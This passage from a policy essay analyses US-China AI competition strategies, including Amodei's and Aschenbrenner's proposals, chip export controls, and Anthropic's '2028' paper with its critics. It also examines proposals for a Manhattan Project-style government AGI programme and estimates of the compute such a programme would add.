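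Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both use a lead in AI to bargain, but they would offer different terms. Aschenbrenner would approach China once an American victory was certain and promise not to interfere in its affairs. Amodei would first win over other countries, then rely largely on China's isolation to pressure it into an agreement. He also wants the coalition to promote democracy, which China's rulers would almost certainly see as interference.

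### Why hold China back as well as speed up

Amodei explained the link with safety in the ChinaTalk interview. If the two countries are level, he said, each will keep pushing ahead because AI has so much economic and military value. People will also object to any American safety law on the grounds that China would jump ahead, an objection he called "absolutely correct". No authority stands above the United States and China that could bind them both, the way one law can bind all American companies.

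A lead would ease the dilemma. Amodei suggested that with a two-year lead, American developers might spend six months making sure their systems were safe, which is almost the same example that Aschenbrenner uses. A country can gain such a lead by accelerating, but that leaves it less time to be careful. Export controls widen the gap by slowing rivals instead. Amodei admitted that this approach "may be futile", and he thought the United States would need to accelerate somewhat anyway.

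Amodei considered a lead of more than two years infeasible, and thought even two years would require companies to stop China from stealing their best models. After that, he thought, the world would need some form of international governance, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. "The plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries," he said, adding that he did not think such a plan would work. He still argues that a lead gives democracies room to be cautious. "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) says they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

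By January 2026 Amodei was writing more about what would happen if the strategy failed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he compares a country without powerful AI, facing a military that has it, to mice at war with humans. He argues that defenders could build their own drones and cyberdefences only if they had comparably powerful AI. Because each generation of AI helps build the next, the leader might also pull steadily further ahead. This is premise 2, the claim of a decisive advantage, though he presents it only as a risk.

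He would also rather not assume that nuclear deterrence will hold, because he writes that AI might find submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He adds that an aggressor might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that a nuclear response never made sense. The debate over disarming strikes tends to leave out this possibility. A deterrent does not work well against an attack that the victim fails to recognise, though it is hard to say how likely such a takeover is, because he does not describe how a foreign government would get that much access to a population that was on its guard.

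Amodei would not be satisfied with a balance of power, because countries with equally strong AI might be unable to conquer one another but could still permanently repress their own people. Aschenbrenner's deal would leave the Chinese Communist Party free to do that. Amodei wants to prevent it by denying the Party AI chips.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) sets out more detailed rules for the coalition. Members would share chips freely with each other, keep them from adversaries, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and cooperate on unemployment caused by AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Like-minded democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

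### From chips to a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues for the strategy in terms of compute. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. In the second, the gaps remain, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. In this scenario, China has also adopted AI faster and sells cheap, adequate models and data centres to much of the world.

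The argument for the first world goes as follows.

1. Compute largely determines capability. Most past gains came from using more of it, and talent, data and good ideas achieve little without it.
2. An advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. As AI takes over more of the research, this effect grows.
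3. Chinese companies lack compute but stay close through smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation of American models.
4. If the United States and its allies close these routes, they may be able to "lock in" the lead of 12 to 24 months.
5. Such a lead gives democracies time to set rules, reduces the pressure to skip safety testing, and makes safety talks with China more likely to succeed.

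Anthropic supports the first and third steps with two estimates. One is that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes this to an analysis of the two companies' plans, almost certainly the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which gives the same percentages.

| Year | Huawei AI chips assumed | Share of Nvidia's aggregate computing power |
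|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | about 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | about 2% |

The Council on Foreign Relations calls its production figures for Huawei "very aggressive", and the one for 2025 is double the highest public estimate. Huawei's output rises fivefold in the table, but its share falls by more than half because Nvidia's total grows faster. The table compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output. It leaves out China's other chipmakers and every foreign chip that Chinese developers own or rent, so it shows how little China could do with Huawei's chips alone, not how much compute it has.

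The other estimate, which Anthropic credits to "one study," is that America would have roughly eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if the United States first tightened its restrictions. This is a forecast of the policy's effect, so it can't serve as evidence of the present gap.

A rough calculation shows how an elevenfold gap could produce a lead of the promised length. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Suppose a Chinese developer has one eleventh of its American rival's compute. If cost is a fair measure of compute, it can match the rival's model once the compute required has fallen elevenfold, which takes

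ln 11 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years

or about 21 months. On the same assumptions, a lag of six months corresponds to a gap in compute of only two to one. Chinese developers must then either have far more compute than the Huawei figures suggest or be making up for the shortage in some other way, and Anthropic believes both. The calculation also assumes that better methods reach China as fast as they reach American companies. Secrecy would lengthen the lead and leaks would shorten it.

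Anthropic objects to calling the competition with China a "race" because the word "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important, but thinks China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster.

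This is a more modest claim than Aschenbrenner's, and it avoids the objection that AGI is not a single point that one country can reach first. But Anthropic also calls the present a "potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity" and describes a lead that reinforces itself as allies, customers and scientists gather around the leader. If the contest has no end, a country that falls behind in 2028 can recover in 2032. Anthropic's case for urgency therefore requires some version of premise 2, in which an early lead is hard to reverse even without a finish line.

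### Do export controls work?

Anthropic calls the export controls "incredibly successful". Its best evidence comes from Chinese executives, who say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. One described the effect of being able to buy restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". The executives have commercial reasons to want American chips but little reason to invent a shortage, and Chinese officials and state media tend to claim the opposite.

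The controls have also had gaps from the beginning. The first rules, in 2022, restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the power but reduced the communication speed. Engineers found ways to train models despite the slower connections, and Washington closed that gap only in 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, probably had about 50,000 chips of several types, including some 10,000 smuggled or obtained through intermediaries. He was relaying estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which DeepSeek had not confirmed. In his view, the controls were meant to stop a company from getting a million chips, not tens of thousands. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide.

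Anthropic cites later, larger cases, including federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. This is legal because the law covers the sale of chips, not their remote use. In 2025 Amodei was less worried about rented chips, since the owner can cut off access at any time, but he noted that the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

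Anthropic credits the controls when Chinese models lag and blames the loopholes when they come close, so almost any gap would fit its argument. A better test would be to close a particular loophole and see whether the gap widened. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that the controls have made compute scarcer in China, but not yet a forecast that tighter controls would produce a lead of a year or two.

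Critics also fear that controls speed up China's own chip industry. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's reply to the 2028 paper, published in his newsletter ChinAI, raises this danger and the risk that supply chains will reorganise beyond the reach of future controls. Sales figures show that something like this is happening. Chinese suppliers took 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, delivering 1.65 million of some four million AI chips, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia, which had claimed 95% before the sanctions, was down to 55%. Its chief executive has since put its share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Huawei's revenue from AI chips was $7.5 billion in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects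 Chinese companies to supply 86% of a $67 billion domestic market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began in 2022, through the Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund. It adds that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Both points are sound, but they do not fully answer the critics, because the controls gave Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. Alibaba and Tencent would presumably rather have bought from Nvidia. However, the Chinese government has also pressed data centres to buy domestic chips, so Washington is responsible for only part of the change. Market share is also a poor measure of computing power, since Huawei can win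 all of China's orders and still make a small fraction of what Nvidia makes.

Whether Amodei or Ding is right then depends on timing. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but in early 2025 he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He therefore told ChinaTalk that 10 to 15 years is "almost irrelevant". Ding thinks AI may take a decade or more to change the balance of national power. If so, the United States would be giving up its hold on China's chip supply shortly before it mattered most.

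Ding also complains that Amodei's date keeps moving, from 2026 or 2027 in a January 2025 essay to 2028 in the new paper. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic says only that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028. But his wider complaint, that people in AI policy have been hearing "two years away" since 2017, is a reason to ask what the controls would achieve if the forecast is wrong again. They would still have given the United States a few years of advantage, but they would also have led to a stronger Chinese chip industry afterwards.

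### A lead in what, and how does it become power?

In his reply to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard says the argument skips the step from a better model to military domination. He points out that one country can have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a difference in capability counts when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if a Chinese system could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. He would also ask whether a supposed lead works outside a benchmark and can defeat countermeasures.

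Anthropic can meet this demand in one field, cybersecurity. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack by itself. Anthropic reports that the model helped the developers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. This is a specific capability, available at once, with an obvious victim. Ding sees some validity in this point because Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities may oblige a company to share what it finds with the state, though he considers the rules ambiguous. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and the Firefox repairs are an example of AI helping defenders.

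Anthropic's case is weaker outside cyber operations. It says that a government with a new capability in targeting or drone swarms could field it "in weeks, not years", and cites the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have become that short. ChinAI counters with Ding's research on more than ten earlier technologies, all of which took far longer to spread across whole economies. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He expects AI to need similar reorganisation. Three engineers at OpenAI who built a product entirely with AI-written code had to change what their jobs consisted of, and for a while spent their Fridays cleaning up bad output.

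Ukraine shows that an army already at war can update its drones quickly, which is a much smaller task than reorganising a military around AI. But Ding's history may overstate how slowly AI will spread, because AI, unlike electricity, could help people install it. His strongest evidence against Anthropic's fear that China would adopt AI faster than America is that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. However, China leads in industrial robots, which suggests that it adopts some technologies quickly and others slowly, and nobody knows which group AI will resemble.

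Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But three years is longer than both the lead he considered feasible in 2025 and the lead Anthropic hopes for. The comparison may be right for a three-year gap, but it is little help in judging the effect of a one-year gap.

### Would China accept the bargain?

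The strategy is meant to end with adversaries deciding that they are better off not competing. But a government that expected permanent inferiority might instead act while it still could. Bauschard calls an overwhelming American lead a "closing window" from Beijing's point of view. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that US companies were close to AGI. The Cairo Review likewise argues that the winner-takes-all view of AI makes war more likely, possibly over Taiwan. The coalition is especially vulnerable there because its lead depends on the most advanced chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

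Amodei replies that the promised benefits are real. He told ChinaTalk that China could rent American models over the internet to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently, while the provider blocked requests about hydrogen bombs or the location of submarines. Chinese citizens would get most of the benefits without the Chinese military getting the capabilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also promises that each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs.

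That offer might appeal more to Chinese patients than to the Politburo. China would depend on a foreign supplier that could cut it off at any time, and Amodei himself points out how easily the owner of a data centre can do this. Membership would also require the Party to give up AI-powered repression, which it may regard as essential to its survival. Amodei also hopes that autocracies will weaken in the meantime. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagines every dissident carrying an uncensorable AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, one of the activists who brought down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raises the possibility that autocracy will become as unworkable as feudalism did. China's leaders could reasonably conclude from these essays that they would lose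 power as surely by accepting the bargain as by losing the contest, only more slowly.

A defender of the strategy could say that China's rulers will resist American dominance whatever anyone offers, and that a weaker China would resist less effectively. Export controls also work gradually, so unlike a sudden military breakthrough, they give Beijing no single moment at which it must fight or submit. China has lived with them since 2022 without going to war, but its models stayed fairly close to the American ones during that time. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence of how it would react to a growing lead that it did not expect to close.

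Anthropic's hope for safety talks has a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic expects the talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage, because Washington would then have more to offer and more to withhold. The company has good reason to want these talks. By its count, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

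ChinAI responds that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if inspectors one day need to verify an agreement through features built into the chips, because a country that buys no American chips would have none to inspect. Ding allows that the controls may still be justified, and asks only that Anthropic acknowledge this drawback. In 2025 Amodei himself expected compelling evidence that AI endangered both governments to bring them together. Such evidence would matter whatever the size of the American lead. A lead might add bargaining power, but it might also convince Beijing that American talk of safety was a way of keeping China behind.

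### When a democracy has the tools

The entente would give the strongest surveillance systems and weapons ever built to elected governments, which could turn them on their own citizens. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects to Amodei's willingness to arm the American government in particular. It accuses him of describing the terrible power of AI and then handing it to "the world's most lethal military machine", under a president it considers an imperialist. It also calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

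Amodei takes the danger more seriously than that criticism suggests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize or entrench power. He writes that AI tools need so few people to operate them that they could bypass the usual safeguards, some of which are already eroding in some democracies. He compares a democracy armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

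Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would therefore absolutely prohibit mass surveillance and mass propaganda directed at a country's own people. He does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, because Ukraine or Taiwan might need them, but he worries about too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could command an army of drones without any soldier's agreement.

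Existing law would not reliably enforce these limits. Amodei gives the example of a government that records every conversation held on a public street. This would probably be constitutional in the United States, he thinks, and it used to be harmless because nobody could listen to so many recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes several remedies:

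- a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons
- an "off switch" for such weapons in the hands of judges or a legal review panel
- an end to the government's freedom to buy personal data from private companies for bulk analysis
- a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested some of these limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, the latter because Amodei did not consider current models reliable enough. The Pentagon said that it wanted to do neither, but that a supplier could not dictate how the military used what it bought. When Anthropic still refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain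 risk, a designation intended for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. OpenAI meanwhile announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections.

The episode shows that Anthropic would accept a serious loss to keep its limits. It also shows why the demand for "any lawful purpose" mattered, since the street recordings and purchased data Amodei describes might both qualify. But a contract binds only one supplier, and a government that dislikes the terms can look for another. The Pentagon also had a point in principle, because voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. Amodei largely agrees. He writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such AI, and he wants legislation to set the limits.

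Congress would have to pass that legislation before the tools became decisive, and Amodei himself complains that it can take several years to act. His strategy therefore requires the coalition to get ahead of China within a few years and its members to bind their own governments at least as quickly. The 2028 paper has a programme for the first task but says very little about the second. If the coalition gains its lead without the safeguards, premise 4 loses much of its force, because the difference between democratic and authoritarian control of AI depends on those safeguards.

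### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Tighter controls would leave its Chinese competitors with less compute, action against distillation would protect its products from imitation, and a government campaign to export American AI would help it find customers. It would lose little from a ban on chip sales to China, unlike Nvidia, which argues against one. Ding adds in ChinAI that several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, and that other experts hope to. He thinks this helps to explain why the 2028 paper met so little criticism. He also finds Anthropic's complaints about copying odd, because the company paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books.

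In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Michael Froman told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of putting its mission first "all marketing", and asked for examples. Amodei's essays contain several. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists AI companies among the actors that might abuse AI to gain power, since they could, for instance, brainwash their own users, and he admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. He says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asks for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models, including Anthropic's, and for a government power to block their release.

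Amodei invokes China to argue for chip controls but also supports safety rules, which sets Anthropic apart from the part of the industry that invokes China to avoid regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against such rules. A cynic could answer that a large company bears the cost of regulation more easily than a small one. But Amodei said in his February 2026 public statement on the Pentagon dispute that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Anthropic lost that revenue by restricting access to its models, however, and the chip controls it recommends cost it almost nothing.

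## Proposals for a government-backed AGI project

Under Amodei's strategy, private companies build AI while Washington protects their supply of chips. Other hawks want the government to organise the work. The two best-known proposals borrow from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but give the government very different jobs.

### The Commission's recommendation

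Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, and its advice is not binding. All twelve approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

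The Commission asked Congress to provide money and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items that AI developers need. Under the Defense Production Act, suppliers must fill orders that the government has given a priority rating before ordinary commercial orders. DX is the higher of the two ratings, so a DX order also goes ahead of most military ones. A manufacturer of electrical transformers, for example, would have to serve the AGI project before a utility that had ordered first. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority, called AAA, as Berg and Ho (2025) note in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI.

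A DX rating would help less with chips. American law can require Nvidia to fill a customer's orders first, but that would not increase TSMC's output in Taiwan.

The recommendation does not specify who would command the AGI system, who could halt its development, or how anyone would test it or prevent its theft. It also leaves the goal unclear. The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which describes superintelligence. Officials drafting the contracts would need to know which of the two the government was buying.

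Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the Commission had left the design to the executive branch. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks "along the way". His answer defends premise 4, that authoritarian control would be far worse, but the question was about premise 7, that the winner can control what it builds. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, thought the Trump administration might accept some regulation when asked about it, but he worried more about complacency while China "surged ahead".

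### The evidence that China was racing

When the report came out, the commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence-software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and found none. By his account, AGI appears only a handful of times in almost 800 pages, always in the recommendation that the United States build it.

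The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission collected a good deal of evidence about Chinese AI in general. A chapter of its report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), covers China's 2017 AI plan, a newer "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through industry, and more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014. It also cites a study of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to concern AI, and most of those were for autonomous vehicles, surveillance and reconnaissance, or maintenance and logistics. The Commission warns that this sample is dated.

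These facts show that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI and use it in factories and armed forces, but not that it has a programme to build a machine that can do everything people can. Some of the chapter's evidence suggests that the United States had time, since it was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models. Industry insiders thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said at least two. The Commission also thought censorship might hold Chinese developers back, because they had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that a model's answers were politically safe.

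Lovely also found elementary mistakes in the chapter, which refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company. The mistakes suggest that no specialist checked the text, but they are not evidence about whether China is racing. Lovely does not claim to know that China isn't. He compares Helberg's statement to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had dozens.

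In addition to citing China's intentions, Helberg argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. If AGI is such a change, the United States has a reason to pursue it whatever China is doing, but it has a reason to race only if it has a close competitor.

Kuiken answered the question of evidence more directly. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. His argument has some merit, since a secret programme would leave few traces in public documents, and DeepSeek's R1 did surprise Washington two months after the report. However, R1 was evidence about how far behind Chinese companies were, not about what their government was trying to build. And a policy of assuming the worst could justify a race at any time,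 in 2017 as well as in 2024.

The Commission's own staff have since described China's aims differently. In *Two Loops* (2026), Luong explains that the Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" means broadly capable AI in official documents, and that the government values such AI for goals like higher manufacturing productivity. Kyle Chan likewise told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Both accounts concern official policy, which could change, and individual Chinese companies may have other aims.

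### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Five months before the Commission reported, Aschenbrenner described a much more ambitious scheme in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mainly as a forecast, expecting some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that once officials understood what superintelligence could do, they would not leave it to a start-up, just as they would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

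He does not expect literal nationalisation, although he doesn't rule it out. The government's relationship with the AI laboratories might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the laboratories. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

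Aschenbrenner argues from the history of the atomic bomb that governments start late and badly. Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939, but the resulting committee did little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. When the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects the same with AI, but thinks an earlier start would be better because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and build a working organisation. If they step in only during an intelligence explosion, China may already have stolen the secrets.

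He would also bring in allies: Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and other democracies for their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and Britain had to build its own bomb. An ally asked to hand over its best laboratory would probably want a firmer guarantee.

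The Commission's proposal is more modest than Aschenbrenner's, which would replace competition between companies with a single organisation. The Commission would use public money to speed up the existing industry. Its contracts could go to several competing companies, each of which would keep its own staff and models.

### Which reasons require a single project?

Hawks give several reasons for government involvement, and most of them do not require the laboratories to merge.

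Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify a government project, because no private company could withstand Chinese espionage without strict vetting, guarded data centres and help from American intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the security consultancy Gladstone AI, makes a similar case and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. But the government could protect several companies without merging them, as it already does with contractors that do classified work on their own premises. Merging them would leave fewer sites to guard, but it would also let one spy steal everything. The Manhattan Project gathered many of its best scientists at Los Alamos, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

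Another reason is legitimacy. Aschenbrenner points out that democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces, and he thinks the same should apply to what could be the most powerful weapon of all. He fears that the head of a private laboratory could stage a coup, since AI would by then have replaced most of the employees who might refuse to help. This is a good argument for public control over how anyone uses the most dangerous systems, but it does not show that one organisation must build them. Boeing and Lockheed Martin, for example, both sell combat aircraft to the Pentagon, which decides how to use them. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner adds that companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and he admits that his own plan is far more privatised than that.

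His better argument for a merger is the need for a single command. He imagines that safety tests are ambiguous and a three-month delay might resolve them, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone would have to decide for the whole country whether to pause, because if one American laboratory paused alone, another would take its place. Ordinary regulation could bind all the laboratories, but he thinks it would be too slow when the situation was changing every week.

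Congress could deal with much of this by leaving the companies separate and giving one official the power to delay any large training run. The official would know less about each system than the director of a merged project would, but might find it easier to order a delay because they would not be responsible for winning the race.

### Concentration of power

Merging rival laboratories into one project would remove some of the protection that their competition provides. Researchers who object to what their employer is doing can now move to a competitor, and Congress can ask one company's experts about another company's claims. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the only organisation that understood the most powerful AI would answer to the president.

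He replies that the alternative is worse. He writes that American courts, laws and constitutional customs have restrained the government for more than two centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that the armed forces could already seize power, and that the country does not prevent this by letting private companies keep nuclear arsenals.

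This argument is persuasive about nuclear weapons, but a superintelligence might be able to run a police force or an administration, which nuclear weapons can't do. Aschenbrenner cites generals refusing illegal orders as a check that works, but their refusal would matter less once machines carried out the orders. As safeguards, he proposes that key officials should need Senate confirmation and that Congress should know about the project. In the Second World War, by contrast, the government kept the bomb secret from most of Congress and even from the vice president. He concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate, although he considers the design of the project more important than almost everything else in AI policy.

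### How much computing power would it add?

Scale is the remaining reason for a government project, and the easiest to test. Berg and Ho assume that the government would pool private computing power and that total investment would reach the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak. At the Apollo level, this would be about $244 billion a year. Over three years, they calculate, the money would pay for a training run of

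0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The first factor is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips offering 30% better value each year. The next three factors are the operations per second that a dollar buys, the number of seconds in a 100-day run, and the fraction of the chips' capacity that developers can use in practice. The final 2 accounts for faster, less precise arithmetic.

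Berg and Ho's other method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales, gives 27 million H100-type chips and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settle on about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply this power.

Since Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025, private spending has far outgrown the historical programmes. The 2025 figures come from estimates that Luong cites, and the 2026 figures come from company plans that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. All shares are calculated using the same US economy of about $30.5 trillion, the size that Berg and Ho's figures imply.

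| Programme or companies | Spending per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo-era NASA at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, 2025 | at least $350 billion | at least 1.1% |
| The same four companies, planned for 2026 | about $725 billion | about 2.4% |

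The four companies therefore plan to invest almost three times as much in 2026 as an Apollo-scale AI project would. The United States also does not need public money to outspend China. Luong puts 2025 investment by China's main cloud providers at less than $40 billion, although a Bank of America estimate for the whole country went as high as $98 billion.

The comparison makes the companies look somewhat stronger than they are, because much of their money pays for serving customers and renting out computers, and it is divided among four rivals. A national project could put far more of its chips into a single model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling chips, with no extra money, would give the largest developer four to five times as much compute, which they equate with about a year of growth at the usual fourfold annual rate.

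A year of growth in compute is not a year of progress in AI, however. If better methods also cut the cost of a given model fourfold a year, as Amodei told ChinaTalk, the two trends together amount to a sixteenfold improvement every year. A single gain of 4.5 times is then worth

ln 4.5 / ln 16 ≈ 0.54 years

or about six and a half months. That would roughly double the current American lead, so a merger could matter a great deal to someone who believes that months are decisive. But the gain would come only once, and the merger would use up some of it. Teams with different software and chips would have to learn to work together, and Berg and Ho note that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time however much money is available. They also warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for starting such a project, could cut off the supply of chips.

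### How good is the comparison with 1942?

AI companies already sell their products all over the world, and a government project that took over their data centres would disrupt the sales that help to pay for the chips. The Manhattan Project did not face this problem because atomic bombs had no commercial market. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses can follow military ones, as when Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. However, Boeing's airline customers were not already relying on the bombers in the way that AI companies' customers rely on their products.

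An AGI project would also be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, which employed tens of thousands of people without the public finding out what they were making. The leading AI researchers are well known, Chinese companies study each new American model, and a debate in Congress about trillions of dollars would be public. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved because of the danger of abuse, so the Chinese government would know about his project from the beginning and might feel threatened enough to act against it.

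Not everyone would agree on when the project had succeeded, either. The first bomb test immediately showed that the Manhattan Project had worked, but no comparable test exists for AGI, especially as the Commission defines it.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that AI companies will reach AGI by scaling up and that it will be essential to military power, but denies that a government takeover follows. Electricity, aerospace and the internet all became essential to defence without the state taking over their development. A commenter objects that none of them had a bottleneck like enriched uranium, which is hard to produce and fairly easy to monitor. AI does have one, in the huge clusters of chips needed for training. This is a good defence of the Manhattan Project analogy, but it mainly shows that a government could control AI development if it wanted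 to, which it could do by licensing the clusters, without owning them or merging the companies.

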